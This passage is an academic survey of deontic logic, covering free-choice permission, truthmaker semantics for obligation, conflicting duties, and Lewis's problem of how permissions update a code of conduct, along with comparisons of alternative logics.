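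For Fine, the lack of a permission to do A ("not PA") does not imply an obligation not to do A, O(not A). There may be several ways to do A, only some of them unacceptable, or the code might not deal with A at all. For example, no ideal course at Albert's dinner includes singing, so he has no strict permission to sing, but no ideal course includes refraining from singing either, so singing is not forbidden.

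Singing is weakly permitted, and we can now say what that means:

**X is weakly permitted if and only if at least one ideal course contains no act that exactly contravenes X.**

This makes weak permission the absence of a duty to refrain, which, as Shi notes, is how logicians generally treat it. It behaves much like permission in standard deontic logic. If Albert may weakly do A, he may weakly do A or B, and a weak permission to do A or B guarantees only that at least one of them is weakly permitted. But weak permission does satisfy double prohibition, so someone who wants to follow English could read "may" as strict permission and "may not" as the denial of weak permission.

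The clause also exposes a gap in the dinner code. The host meant to allow one dessert, and having both is not strictly permitted. Yet none of the three courses contains an act of declining a dessert, so no course contravenes "have tiramisu and zabaglione", and having both is weakly permitted. To forbid it, the host has to add the refusals:

- have tiramisu, decline zabaglione, thank the host and leave the spoons
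- have zabaglione, decline tiramisu, thank the host and leave the spoons
- decline both, thank the host and leave the spoons

Every course now contains an act that contravenes having both desserts, but Albert may still choose either one. A code that lists only good conduct can therefore be precise about what it permits and still forbid very little.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit permission

The distinction between weak and strict permission is too coarse for someone who needs to know where a permission came from. *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of permission. Its system uses possible states rather than exact acts, and a finite list of permissions that a designer has written.

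- **Explicit.** The sentence itself is on the list. Nothing else follows from this about what is on the list, so "A" can be there without "A or A".
- **Implicit.** A state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every listed permission that the other one satisfies. B is implicitly permitted in circumstances A if B holds in at least one of the best states where A holds.
- **Tacit.** B is not defeasibly prohibited. A defeasible prohibition on B exists when the rules yield an implicit permission for not-B but none for B.

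If Ann has explicit permission to post a letter, it does not follow that she has explicit permission to post it or burn it. The inference does hold for implicit permission, because any state where she posts the letter is also one where she posts it or burns it.

Their case study is a robot at a road junction. The designer lists two permissions: the robot may cross when the light is green, and it may cross when the light is green or flashing orange and no vehicle is approaching from the right. Given that crossing in good conditions is possible, the rules yield an implicit permission to cross on green, but none to cross on red.

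Under the definitions, however, crossing on red is tacitly permitted. The list contains no permission to stay put on red, so nothing makes crossing defeasibly prohibited. Ciabattoni and colleagues warn that an agent should not act on a tacit permission alone, which amounts to refusing by default. The designer could also add "on red, the robot may wait", which would make crossing on red defeasibly prohibited as long as waiting is possible.

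Obligation mirrors prohibition in this system. B is defeasibly obligatory when the rules yield an implicit permission for B and none for not-B. The robot's list includes permission to cross on green but no permission to wait there, so the robot is obliged to cross. Ciabattoni and colleagues call such obligations defeasible because, as in their abstract example, the obligation disappears once the designer also permits the opposite. The result is odd, since an offer of gin does not normally oblige anyone to drink it, and a designer who uses this system must permit refusal as well.

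*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) includes a further kind of permission, called dynamic permission. An action is dynamically permitted if prohibiting it would prevent someone from exercising an explicit permission. For instance, if a club lets a member use its boat, she may enter the boathouse where it is kept, even though no rule explicitly permits it.

### Obligations that leave a choice

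Suppose Ann's only ideal course is to post her letter. Under the limited-choice clause, she must post it. The clause also implies that she must post it or burn it, since posting it complies with that instruction too. Ross's inference is therefore valid again, this time for obligation.

Fine's "free-choice" clause blocks it by adding a second condition:

**OX is true if and only if every ideal course contains an act that exactly complies with X, and every act that exactly complies with X is part of an ideal course.**

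These are the two conditions of his test for when one command follows from another, except that the code replaces the first command. Burning the letter is not part of any ideal course, so "post the letter or burn it" is not obligatory.

A milder version of Ross's inference remains. Suppose there are two ideal courses. In one, Ann posts the letter, and in the other she posts it and buys a newspaper. She posts the letter in both, and buying a newspaper is part of one, so "Ann must post the letter or buy a newspaper" is true even under the free-choice clause. If she only buys a newspaper, she has complied with this instruction but failed in her duty to post the letter. The clause ensures that each option is part of some ideal course, but not that taking one makes the other unnecessary.

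A free-choice obligation to do A and another to do B also do not always combine into a free-choice obligation to do both. Suppose a strict dinner has two ideal courses of action, drinking red wine with beef and drinking white wine with fish. Each guest has a free-choice obligation to drink one of the wines and another to eat one of the dishes. But there is no free-choice obligation to drink one of the wines and eat one of the dishes, since that would let a guest drink red wine with fish. Limited-choice obligations do combine, because a course of action that contains a way of doing A and a way of doing B also contains their fusion.

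### Requiring particular acts

Anglberger, Faroldi and Korbmacher treat obligation as they treat permission, but use each act's sphere of requirements:

**An act exactly makes OA true if and only if its sphere of requirements contains at least one act that exactly carries out A.**

OA is true if somebody has performed such an act. The clause has "at least one" where the clause for permission has "every".

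They use it to solve Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox. A passer-by ought to help a man who has been robbed. If we write this as O(A and B), with A for "the passer-by helps the man" and B for "the man has been robbed", closure under consequence gives OB, which means that it ought to be the case that the man has been robbed.

One might answer that B is a circumstance of the duty, not something the passer-by must bring about. In Fine's system, O applies only to instructions, so B would not belong under O. Anglberger and colleagues therefore add a case where both parts are acts. A nurse must give a patient medicines A and B, which together will heal him, but medicine A alone might kill him. It seems wrong to conclude that the nurse must give him medicine A.

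The model has three atomic acts: the doctor's instruction, giving medicine A and giving medicine B. Only the instruction has been carried out so far, in the sense that the doctor has issued it. Its sphere of requirements contains only the fusion of giving A and giving B. That fusion exactly carries out "give A and B", so the nurse must give both. But it does not exactly carry out "give A" or "give B", so neither is obligatory alone.

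Both of Fine's clauses make giving medicine A obligatory, because any course that contains both medicines contains medicine A. As with the cook who may turn on the gas, his defence would be that the nurse also has a duty to give medicine B, which she violates by giving only A. This defence works as long as she can give both. If the ward has run out of medicine B, a separate duty to give A is dangerous, and the 2016 semantics correctly omits it.

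### What the list of requirements costs

The 2016 clause validates Ross's inference for obligation because it uses "at least one" where the clause for permission uses "every", the word that produces free choice. A required act that carries out "post the letter" also carries out "post the letter or burn it".

A more serious problem is that an obligation to do A or B cannot leave the choice open. If O(A or B) is true, some required act exactly carries out "A or B". That act must carry out A or carry out B, so OA is true or OB is true. Anglberger and colleagues prove that O(A or B) and "OA or OB" even have the same exact truthmakers. On this account, a club that requires members to pay a fee or help at the summer fair therefore requires one of these in particular.

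One of the paper's sample derivations extends this to prohibitions, making O(not (A and B)) equivalent to "O(not A) or O(not B)". A ban on drinking and driving would have to be a ban on drinking or a ban on driving. This rules out the dinner-party rule against speaking while eating, which was meant to let guests do either one separately.

The problem arises even without "or". The acts in this semantics are particular acts, such as one train journey at 8:04, and most duties leave some details open. If Ann may use any postbox, no particular posting is required, so "post the letter" is not obligatory in this semantics. The nurse's model avoids this by having only one way of giving each medicine. A better sphere of requirements would contain sets of alternatives, with a duty to perform at least one act from each set.

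Double prohibition fails here too, even when we express prohibitions with O. A museum that requires visitors to refrain from both photography and phone use is requiring one compound act. As with the medicines, a duty to do the whole doesn't imply a duty to do each part, so the museum would have to list the two requirements separately.

The table compares the three clauses, assuming that the code has at least one ideal course.

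| Inference | Fine, limited choice | Fine, free choice | Anglberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OA to O(A or B) | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| From O(A and B) to OA | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| From OA and OB to O(A and B) | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| From O(A or B) to "OA or OB" | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| From OA to PA | Fails | Holds | Fails |

### Obligatory but not permitted

In the nurse's model, giving both medicines is obligatory, but no act is permitted because every sphere of permissions is empty. It sounds absurd, though, to tell someone that she must do something but may not do it. Anglberger and colleagues list the step from OA to PA among the familiar principles that fail in their semantics, and leave it for later work.

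Adding every required act to the permitted ones would make the nurse's duty permissible, but it would not validate the principle that OA implies PA. OA is true if at least one way of doing A is required, while PA is true only if every way of doing A is permitted. If the doctor requires an injection and forbids tablets, the nurse must give the medicine, but not every way of giving it is permitted.

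Fine's limited-choice clause has the same mismatch with his clause for permission. In both cases, the principle that obligation implies permission would also allow von Wright's argument from Ann's duty to post the letter to permission to burn it. An account that accepts Ross's inference for O and free choice for P therefore can't let obligation imply permission. Fine's free-choice clause can, because it rejects Ross's inference, and it does so by including PX as its second condition.

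*A logic for default deontic reasoning* keeps the principle by stipulating that every obligation counts as a permission, and restricts free choice instead. Without the restriction, someone with a duty to pay a bill would also have permission not to pay it.

### When duties conflict

Albert promised both to stay until midnight and to be home by eleven, so he has no ideal course he can perform and therefore no permissions. Under the limited-choice clause, every act is also obligatory, because "every ideal course contains it" is true of any act when there are no ideal courses. A conflict that makes everything obligatory is called a deontic explosion.

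Fine avoids the problem by allowing inconsistent ideal acts. The act space already contains impossible fusions, so the code can include a course of action in which Albert stays until midnight, is home by eleven, thanks his host and takes no spoons. Albert is then obliged to keep both promises, but still not to take a spoon. The drawback is that he is also permitted to stay until midnight and be home by eleven, a permission he cannot use.

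In the 2016 semantics, each promise creates its own requirement. Albert must stay, and he must go home, but he has no duty to do both, because separate obligations do not combine.

Avoiding explosion is only part of the task. In his chapter of the *Handbook* edited by Gabbay and colleagues, Lou Goble sets three requirements for a logic of conflicting duties. It must treat conflicts as consistent, it must not make everything obligatory when one occurs, and it must explain why certain ordinary arguments seem valid. Two of these arguments are:

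- Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service. He ought not to fight in the army. So he ought to perform alternative service.
- Jones ought to tell a joke and sing a song. So he ought to tell a joke.

The 2016 semantics supports neither argument. Jones's has the same form as the nurse argument, which Anglberger and colleagues set out to block. In Smith's case, one authority may require him to fight and another may forbid it. "Fight or perform alternative service" is then obligatory because fighting is, so it doesn't follow that Smith must perform alternative service.

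Explosion is easy to derive from principles that seem reasonable:

1. OA and O(not A). (Assumption: a conflict of duties.)
2. O(A and not A). (From 1, by combining obligations.)
3. O(A and not A and B). (From 2, by replacement of equivalents, since both contradictions are false in every world.)
4. OB. (From 3, by the inference from whole to part.)

Refusing to combine obligations blocks line 2, but it also blocks the usual derivation of Smith's conclusion, which combines his two duties into one. Goble considers combining only compatible duties. This preserves Smith's argument, but under closure it makes every possible act obligatory. From OA we get O(A or B), and from O(not A) we get O(not A or B). These two duties are compatible whenever B is possible, so we may combine them, and their combination is equivalent to B. If we instead keep combination but give up the inference from whole to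 part, we lose both Smith's argument and Jones's.

Goble's logic BDL changes the rule behind line 3. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) sets out its axioms:

- O(A and B) implies OA.
- OA and OB together imply O(A and B).
- O(A or B) and O(not B) together imply OA.
- If A and B are equivalent in a restricted sense, OA and OB are equivalent.

The first axiom gives Jones's conclusion and the third gives Smith's. The restricted equivalence in the fourth does not hold between "A and not A" and "A and not A and B", so the explosion stops at line 3, just as the wallet derivation was stopped. According to *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), only BDL and a slight variant meet all three requirements, out of the twelve logics with revised axioms that Goble reviews.

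BDL also drops the principle that whatever is obligatory is possible. The same paper defends this with the example of a parking meter in Sketty that takes only cash. A driver who must pay there, but is prohibited from paying in cash, has a duty she cannot fulfil. The example also counts against the standard principle that whatever is necessary is obligatory, since paying in cash is both unavoidable there and prohibited.

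A truthmaker semantics for BDL can't use the limited-choice clause, because that clause validates Ross's inference, which is incompatible with Smith's argument once duties can conflict. If OA and O(not A) both held, Ross's inference would give O(A or B), and the third axiom would then give OB for any B. The free-choice clause blocks Ross's inference but does not make Smith's argument valid. Suppose one ideal course has Smith impossibly both fighting and not fighting, and another has him performing alternative service and not fighting. Both of his original duties then hold, but alternative service is not obligatory because only the second course includes it.

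Anglberger and Korbmacher (2020), in *Truthmakers and Normative Conflicts*, build on Fine's work to give BDL a truthmaker semantics, and prove that BDL is sound and complete with respect to it. A truthmaker account can therefore allow conflicting duties without explosion and still explain the arguments about Smith and Jones. But BDL's first axiom also applies to the nurse's case, where it once again implies that the nurse must give medicine A.

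BDL does not determine which promise Albert should keep. *Deontic logic in a reason-based semantics* (PhilEvents) presents a framework that starts from the facts that count as reasons for an action and models how they interact to support it. It is meant to give a finer account of conflicts like Albert's.

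## Granting and withdrawing permissions

A code of conduct fixes what people may do at a given time, but employers, parents and hosts keep changing theirs. Adding a prohibition is fairly simple, but when someone permits what used to be forbidden, it is harder to say what else becomes permitted. David Lewis raised this question in *A problem about permission* (1975).

### Lewis's game

Lewis describes a game with a Master, a Slave and an onlooker called the Kibitzer. At any time, some possible worlds are permissible, and Lewis calls the set of them the sphere of permissibility. The sphere contains every world at the start, and the Slave tries to keep the actual world inside it. A world is accessible if the past still leaves it open.

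"The Slave must do A" and "the Slave may do A" have the same truth conditions as in standard deontic logic, with the worlds that are both accessible and permissible as the ideal ones. If the Master says either sentence to the Slave when it would otherwise be false, the sphere of permissibility changes to make it true, if that is possible. If the Slave says the same sentence to the Kibitzer, he is only reporting what is required or permitted, and he may be wrong.

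A command to do A shrinks the sphere of permissible worlds to those where A holds. Removing any more would demand something the Master did not command, and adding any would permit something he did not permit. The only awkward case is a command to do something impermissible. Suppose the Master orders the Slave at dawn to carry rocks all day, and at noon orders him to do a lighter job instead. The second order leaves no accessible world in the sphere, so nothing the Slave can do is permissible. Lewis blames the Master, who he says should have permitted the lighter job before commanding it.

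Lewis shows that permission to do A should not add every world where A holds to the sphere of permissible worlds. In his example, the Slave is under orders to carry rocks every day of the week and to leave the Master's wine alone. On Thursday the Master tells him that he may take Friday off. In some of the worlds where the Slave does so, he takes Saturday off too, and in others he spends Friday in the wine cellar. The Master has presumably not permitted either. The new sphere should therefore contain all the old worlds and only some of those where the Slave has Friday off, but the Master has not said which.

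### Five ways to choose the worlds

Lewis considers five answers and finds none of them satisfactory:

1. **Add as few worlds as possible.** The smallest addition is a single world, which would settle every detail of the holiday. Even a Slave who had to spend the day at prayer could choose when to take a breath.
2. **Add the worlds most similar to the permissible ones.** Lifting weights in a gymnasium is the holiday most like carrying rocks, so the Slave would have to spend Friday doing that.
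3. **Add the worlds that were closest to being permissible.** This requires a ranking of impermissible worlds, and we would need to know how each command or permission changes the ranking.
4. **Add the worlds that suit the Master's purposes.** A Slave who knows those purposes hardly needs commands, and one who doesn't know them can't work out what has become permissible. He might know just enough to need some guidance and still understand it, but Lewis doubts that the game depends on so delicate a balance.
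5. **Strike out the requirement that conflicts with the permission.** This works only if we list the requirements in the right way.

The last proposal comes closest to what people seem to do. Lewis tests it on three lists, which are given here for the two days that remain:

- Carry rocks on Friday. Carry rocks on Saturday. Never drink the wine.
- Carry rocks every morning. Carry rocks every afternoon. Never drink the wine.
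- Carry rocks on Friday or drink the wine. Carry rocks on Saturday or drink the wine. Never drink the wine.

With the first list, we strike out Friday's work and get the right result. With the second, a free Friday conflicts with both work requirements, and striking out both frees Saturday as well. With the third, no single requirement conflicts with a free Friday, but the first and last together do. If we strike out the ban on wine, the Slave may spend both days drinking. The same worlds satisfy each list, so the sphere doesn't determine which list to use.

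### Removing part of a prohibition

Yablo (2011), in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, adds that a permission should cancel the relevant commands completely, so that they no longer affect what is allowed. In the weightlifting case, the cancelled order to carry rocks still affects what the Slave may do. Ranking worlds by how impermissible they are can cause the same problem. If someone forbids eating animals and then allows eating lobster, only nibbling a lobster would become permissible, because nibbling one was less impermissible than eating a whole one.

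Yablo tries to rescue the fifth proposal by ruling out unreasonable lists. Permission to do A should add some worlds where A holds and no others. He proves that any list with this result amounts to two requirements, "do not do A" and a second one that leaves A open. The permission cancels the first. But many different second requirements would, together with "do not do A", give the old sphere. Yablo chooses between them by looking at why each world was impermissible:

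**After permission to do A, a world is still impermissible if and only if it was impermissible for some reason that does not imply A.**

Suppose the Slave has both Friday and Saturday off. That world was impermissible partly because he missed Saturday, which he could have done even if he had worked on Friday, so it remains impermissible. If he misses only Friday, the sole reason against that world implies that he has Friday off, so the permission removes that reason. The ban on wine still rules out a Friday in the wine cellar, and lifting weights has no special status.

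This depends on what counts as a reason. "He missed at least one day" is also true in the world where he misses only Friday, and it does not imply that he missed Friday. If it counted as a reason, that world would stay impermissible and the permission would have no effect. Exact truthmaker semantics excludes it, because what makes "he missed Friday or he missed Saturday" true is his missing one day or the other, not some further, less specific fact.

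Removing the reasons against a world is not enough to make it permissible. Suppose the Master orders the Slave to carry exactly one shovel and keep it clean, and later permits him not to carry exactly one. If he carries two and one is dirty, the dirty shovel still counts against him. If he carries none, nothing counts against him, but nothing satisfies the remaining requirement of cleanliness. Yablo leaves it indeterminate whether that world is permissible.

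In *What difference might and may make* (2015), Nuffer argues that Yablo's subtraction fails and offers a rule based on the part-whole relations among the truthmakers of the accepted propositions. Yablo returned to the problem with Daniel Rothschild in *Permissive Updates* (2023). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, truthmaker semantics can define updates that capture more than Lewis could with worlds alone. Rothschild and Yablo start from the truthmakers of the proposition that everything is OK, which play much the same role as Fine's ideal courses of action.

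### Updating a code of conduct

Because ideal courses have parts, we can update a code by changing only the relevant parts. To add a command, we fuse each ideal course with each way of carrying out the command and discard the impossible results. To add a permission, we keep the old courses and do the following:

**For each ideal course and each way of doing what is newly permitted, keep the largest part of the course that is compatible with that way, and fuse the two.**

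Let f be carrying rocks on Friday, s carrying them on Saturday, n leaving the wine alone and o taking Friday off. Before the Master relents, the only ideal course is f + s + n. Its largest part compatible with o is s + n, so the permission adds o + s + n as a second ideal course. The Slave may now take Friday off, but every ideal course still includes working on Saturday and leaving the wine alone. The new course doesn't specify how he spends his Friday off, so going to the beach and lifting weights are both weakly permitted.

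Lewis's three lists now give the same code. If Friday's work is the fusion of a morning's and an afternoon's carrying, grouping the work by day or by time of day makes no difference. The third list yields f + s + n and three other fusions, each of which includes both drinking the wine and leaving it alone. We discard those three as impossible, leaving only f + s + n.

However, Lewis could ask why f and s are separate acts. If the writer of the code treats a whole week's carrying as one act with no parts, a free Friday conflicts with the whole act, so the Slave gets Saturday off too. The answer has to be that Friday's carrying really is part of the week's carrying, so an act space without it is incomplete. This is more convincing than preferring one list of requirements to another, but it still makes the result depend on how finely someone describes the acts.

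Acts also help with a case that Lewis's rules do not address, in which the Master permits something that is not strictly forbidden. In Yablo's example, the Slave has the day off, and at noon the Master says that he may visit his mother this week. The Slave was already allowed to visit her today, so in Lewis's game the sphere stays the same. Yablo suggests treating such a permission as if a tacit ban came just before it. Fine's clause requires every way of visiting her to be part of an ideal course, so the permission was not yet true, and the update adds courses with visits on the other days.

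### When a new permission meets old duties

Sometimes a course has more than one largest part compatible with the newly permitted act. Suppose the Slave must fetch water and firewood before noon, and the Master lets him sleep until eleven. He then has time for only one errand. The structure of the acts does not determine what to do here, so we could either let him choose, by adding a course for each errand, or ask the Master which errand matters more.

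Lewis ends with a case from Thomas Cornides. A child hears two commands: play only if you do your homework, and watch television only if you play. The child is then permitted to watch television and not do the homework. Lewis thinks no principle could clearly settle whether the child may do this without playing.

If we read "A only if B" as "not A, or B", the possible ideal courses before the permission are:

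- not playing and not watching television
- doing the homework and not watching television
- doing the homework and playing

Updating the first gives a course in which the child watches television, skips the homework and does not play. Updating the last gives one in which the child also plays. Under the rule, the answer is therefore yes, which is more definite than Lewis thinks the case supports. A parent who wanted to keep the link between television and play would have to say so.

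In the 2016 semantics of Anglberger, Faroldi and Korbmacher, a new permission doesn't cancel an earlier duty. When the Master permits the Slave to take Friday off, that becomes one of the permitted acts, but the Master's earlier command still requires the Slave to work that day. This may be right when a foreman grants a holiday without the authority to cancel the owner's orders. But when the same person issues both the command and the permission, the permission is useless unless it also cancels the requirement.

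### Taking a permission back

In Lewis's game, withdrawing a permission is the same as forbidding the act, because both leave no accessible, permissible world where the act occurs. With codes, the two can differ. If a host who has permitted singing at the table deletes the courses of action that include it from the code, singing becomes weakly permitted again rather than forbidden.

If the Master orders the Slave on Thursday evening to work on Friday after all, the command turns o + s + n into an impossible course, in which the Slave both works and takes the day off. We must discard that course, because otherwise the holiday would still be part of an ideal course and so still permitted. But Fine keeps impossible courses to represent conflicting duties, so a code that allows for both withdrawn permissions and conflicting duties should discard impossible courses only when a possible one remains.

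Issuing a command and then lifting it need not restore the original rules. In another of Yablo's examples, the Master commands the Slave to work on the Master's birthday, then commands him to work on Friday, and then lifts the Friday requirement. Under Yablo's rule, the Slave must now work on the birthday unless it falls on a Friday. Codes give the same result. When the birthday is a Friday, both commands require the same act, and f + f is f, so the code doesn't record that the Slave had two reasons to work. Preserving the birthday duty would require a separate record of the commands. Lewis considers keeping such a list but finds it too inflexible, since a permission may partly undo several commands without fully undoing any of them.

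A later prohibition can also make a permission useless without mentioning it. The dynamic permissions in *A logic for default deontic reasoning* are meant to expose such conflicts. In one example, people are explicitly permitted to express themselves freely, but a rule forbids this if they are forbidden to print certain cartoons. Banning the cartoons would block the explicit permission, so the logic derives a permission to print them. Lewis's rule for commands would apply the ban without exposing the conflict.

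### Permissions with conditions

Sometimes a duty should disappear along with the act that created it. Suppose the Slave must wear gloves while carrying rocks, and his only ideal course for Friday includes both. The update for a free Friday removes the carrying but keeps the duty to wear gloves, since he can wear them on holiday. The code should have required gloves only if he carries rocks. *Reasoning and Change in a Language Game for Imperative and Permission Sentences* (1984), a Duke University dissertation, argues that Lewis's problem is closely related to the problem of finding the logical form of conditional obligation.

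In *Compliance and Command III*, Fine represents what complies with a conditional instruction as a plan, which assigns an action to every situation. The plan for "take an umbrella if it rains" assigns taking an umbrella to the situation in which it rains, and the null act where nothing is required. Listing the acceptable acts for each situation separately would lose information. Compare these two instructions:

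1. Take an umbrella if it rains and a parasol if it is sunny, or wear a coat if it rains and a hat if it is sunny.
2. Take an umbrella if it rains and wear a hat if it is sunny, or wear a coat if it rains and take a parasol if it is sunny.

Both allow an umbrella or a coat in rain, and a parasol or a hat in sun. But someone who has packed just an umbrella and a parasol is prepared to follow only the first.

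Fine leaves conditional permission for a later paper, but a code might handle it if its members were ideal plans instead of ideal courses. For the farm stall, every ideal plan would assign paying to the situation in which a customer has taken the eggs, and some would also have the customer take them. Someone who asks what to do after taking the eggs would then learn that they must pay. Ideal plans would assign wearing gloves only to situations in which the Slave carries rocks, so the Slave would have no duty to wear them on a free Friday.

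Fine also wants a plan's requirements to stay the same when someone has carried out part of it. A plan for a customer at the stall to take the eggs and pay still requires payment once the customer has taken the eggs.

The condition may concern how things are or what the agent knows. Fine notes that an instruction to thank the gods if the Continuum Hypothesis is true is little use to someone who can't find out whether it is. Similarly, a permission to take Friday off if the quarry has met its target is little use to a Slave who never sees the figures.

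The condition may also be defeasible, so that it holds only when nothing unusual counts against it. Permission to take Friday off if the weather is good then need not cover a fine Friday after a storm has brought down the Master's roof. Starr (2016), in *Expressing permission*, also lets permissions expire when new information comes in, but treats permissions as changes to a preference ordering. With a defeasible permission, the Master doesn't have to list every exception in advance, but the Slave has to judge whether a damaged roof is one of them.

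## Comparing other logics that avoid the unwanted inferences

Logicians have several ways besides exact truthmakers to stop a permission from implying more than its author meant. Three familiar cases are enough to compare them: Albert's desserts for free choice, the stolen wallet for the unwanted conjunction, and Ann's letter for Ross's inference.

### Attaching reasons

Justification logic began as a logic of mathematical proofs. Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues (2023), in *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic*, use it for obligations. Where standard deontic logic has OA, their language has t:A, which means that A is obligatory because of reason t. If s is a reason for "A implies B" and t is a reason for A, then the combined reason s·t is a reason for B. Ross's inference then takes three lines:

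1. t:(post). (Assumption: Ann's promise is a reason to post the letter.)
2. c:(post implies post or burn). (There is a reason for this logical truth.)
3. c·t:(post or burn). (From 1 and 2, by combining the reasons.)

Logical truths do not automatically have reasons. A list called the constant specification determines which axioms have them, so we can block the inference by leaving line 2 without a reason.

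That takes some care, because "A or B" abbreviates "if not A, then B" in this language. If the list gives reasons for the usual axioms about "implies" and for the axiom that a contradiction implies anything, those reasons combine into a reason for line 2, even if line 2 is not on the list. Which axioms to leave out therefore depends on how the logic is set up. Faroldi and colleagues note a similar effect in one of their results, which holds for every constant specification if the basic vocabulary is "implies" and falsehood, but not if it is "and" and "not".

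Their paper deals only with obligation. If we read t:A as "t permits A", free choice does not follow. A reason picks out a set of worlds, and t:A is true when A holds in all of them. "Tiramisu or zabaglione" can hold in every world in the set even if neither disjunct does. We could add free choice as an axiom, but we would also have to drop the rule that no reason supports both A and not-A, since one ticket can permit a trip and permit staying at home.

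With that axiom, the wallet derivation needs a reason for the step from "ask" to "ask and steal, or ask and not steal", and we can again leave that reason out. But the step from "sing and dance" to "dance and sing" needs a reason too. The semantics doesn't help us tell these steps apart, because it separates equivalent sentences by adding impossible worlds, where the usual connections between sentences can fail. A constant specification only records what its author decided, whereas truthmaker semantics explains why one rewording is safe and the other isn't.

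The remedy for Ross's inference requires that some axioms have no reason, but most completeness proofs for logics of this kind assumed that every axiom has one. Faroldi and colleagues give a semantics for which their logic is complete regardless of which axioms are listed as having reasons.

Justification logic is better than a code of conduct at recording where a norm came from. Suppose you have promised Jones to meet him and promised Smith not to. The two promises are different reasons, so the logic can represent both duties without contradiction, provided the language has no operation for pooling reasons. Pooling would combine the promises into a single reason both to meet Jones and not to meet him, which the logic rules out. *Conditional Obligations in Justification Logic* (Faroldi, Rohani and Studer) extends the approach to duties that depend on circumstances.

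### Ignoring the empty set

In Aloni's logic, the literal meaning of "A or B" allows the set of worlds that supports A, or the set that supports B, to be empty, so the sentence behaves classically. Free choice holds only after an operation called pragmatic enrichment excludes empty sets throughout the sentence. Aloni justifies this exclusion on the grounds that speakers avoid contradictions, and only the empty set supports a contradiction.

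"You may do A" is true if some non-empty set of ideal worlds supports A. For the enriched sentence "Albert may have tiramisu or zabaglione" to be true, that set must divide into some worlds where he has tiramisu and some where he has zabaglione. He therefore has each dessert in some ideal world, so he may have either.

Ross's inference fails for enriched sentences because "post or burn" requires an ideal world where Ann burns the letter. The wallet derivation fails because "ask and steal, or ask and not steal" requires an ideal world with a theft. Enrichment can thus distinguish classically equivalent sentences without using acts.

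Aloni's logic also covers sentences that join two permissions with "or", such as "you may email us or you can reach the office by phone". Readers take both options to be allowed. Under Fine's clause, such a sentence guarantees only that one of the permissions holds, so a writer who means to offer a choice has to put both options inside a single permission.

Aloni uses an example to support the view that free choice is part of what people say. A mother tells her son that he may do his homework or help his father in the kitchen. When his father sends him to do his homework, the boy can fairly object that his mother said he could also help in the kitchen. An ordinary implicature would not support such an objection. If his mother had said that Al is French or Italian, and his father replied that Al is both, it would be odd to object that she had said Al was not both.

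The main drawback is that the choice depends on the word "or". If the host says only "you may have a dessert", one ideal world with one dessert makes the sentence true, so Albert doesn't know which dessert is safe to take. The permission is also weak, because stealing a wallet while asking the way counts as permitted if it happens in some ideal world. The code therefore has to forbid theft explicitly.

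### Changing preferences

For Starr, to permit something is to change a ranking of worlds. There are two rankings, one for requirements and one for strict permissions. Before anyone has said anything, every world is acceptable but none is strictly permitted. "You may do A" then works in two steps:

- Check that the requirements do not already exclude A. If they do, the update fails and leaves no worlds at all.
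- Otherwise, add an alternative pair of rankings that favours the best worlds where A holds, and keep the old pair as well.

The old pair remains, so "you may go" and "you may stay" can both be in force, even though no single ranking could place each above the other.

"Or" combines these changes rather than propositions. "You may have tiramisu or zabaglione" therefore adds an alternative for each dessert, and free choice holds. The other two inferences fail because permission to post a letter adds no preference for burning it, and permission to ask the way adds no preference for stealing.

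Starr also blocks the inference from a whole to its part, which Fine accepts. In Starr's example, a mobster who wants to frighten an informer, Jimmy, tells his assistant that she may inject Jimmy with a poison and its antidote, which together cause only minor symptoms. It does not follow that she may inject him with the poison. Fine's clause implies that she may, and only a separate duty to give the antidote protects Jimmy. The 2016 list of permitted acts also blocks the inference.

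The check in the first step causes trouble in Lewis's game. If the Master says "you may take Friday off", the update fails because the requirement to work excludes taking Friday off. He would first have to lift the requirement, and Lewis's problem was how much to lift. The effect of a permission also depends on what came before it. If A is already required, permission to do B amounts to permission to do A and B together.

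Two related accounts also make permission sensitive to what happens. Fusco starts from cases in which what someone ought to do depends on what she actually does, and uses this dependence to explain both Ross's puzzle and free choice. *The case for the strong and conditional analysis of permission* (Li 2025) again makes free choice part of the meaning, but treats permission as a kind of conditional, partly because permissions and conditionals are sensitive to order in similar ways.

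### Using up a permission

Barker's account uses linear logic, in which we must use each premise exactly once. As Aloni describes it, he combines one of that logic's two kinds of "or" with the idea that permission reduces to an implication. In the simplest form of this reduction, "you may do A" means that if you do A, all is well.

In linear logic, permission to do something can be read as the claim that doing it leads to all being well. If having tiramisu or zabaglione leads to all being well, then having tiramisu does, and so does having zabaglione, so free choice holds. Permission to ask the way doesn't imply permission to ask the way and steal a wallet, because linear logic doesn't let us discard the theft as an unused premise. Ross's inference, from permission to post a letter to permission to post it or burn it, fails because we can't infer from the first permission that burning the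 letter leads to all being well.

This approach also tracks quantity. Permission to take one biscuit does not imply permission to take two, because the second biscuit is left over once the permission has been used. An act space can draw this distinction only if it contains a separate act for each biscuit.

But counting causes problems. A day ticket is valid for any number of trips, so the writer has to mark it as reusable with a special sign from linear logic. A more awkward problem is that whistling while asking the way leaves a premise unused, just as stealing does, so the logic needs some other way to separate harmless extras from crimes.

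Starr raises a further problem. Suppose you may vote for Anderson or Brady, and you have voted for Anderson. You can't assume that you may still vote for Brady, but Starr counts Barker's theory among those that fail to predict this. In that theory, the vote for Anderson uses up the permission if the vote is a premise. The difficulty is presumably that "you voted for Anderson" only reports the vote, and a report doesn't use up the permission.

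### Checking each option against the code

Another approach keeps free choice as a default that other rules can override. *Free choice permission is strong permission* (Asher and Bonevac 2005) does this with a conditional in a nonmonotonic logic. Governatori and Rotolo's guarded principle checks each option against what the code forbids. They regard this check as a demand of rationality, but their logic doesn't need it for consistency because an obligation there does not imply a strict permission.

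*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) builds checks into its proofs. Each line of a derivation carries two sets of conditions, one listing what must follow from the facts and norms in use and the other listing what must not. A derivation counts as a proof only if every line meets its conditions.

The earlier example of the unpaid bill combines a permission to work, relax or not pay with a duty to pay. The paper discusses it under the heading "permission explosion", although unrestricted free choice produces just one bad permission here, not permission for everything. The restricted rule lets us infer permission for a single option only if the option does not contradict the code's obligations. We can therefore infer permission to work and permission to relax, but not permission to leave the bill unpaid.

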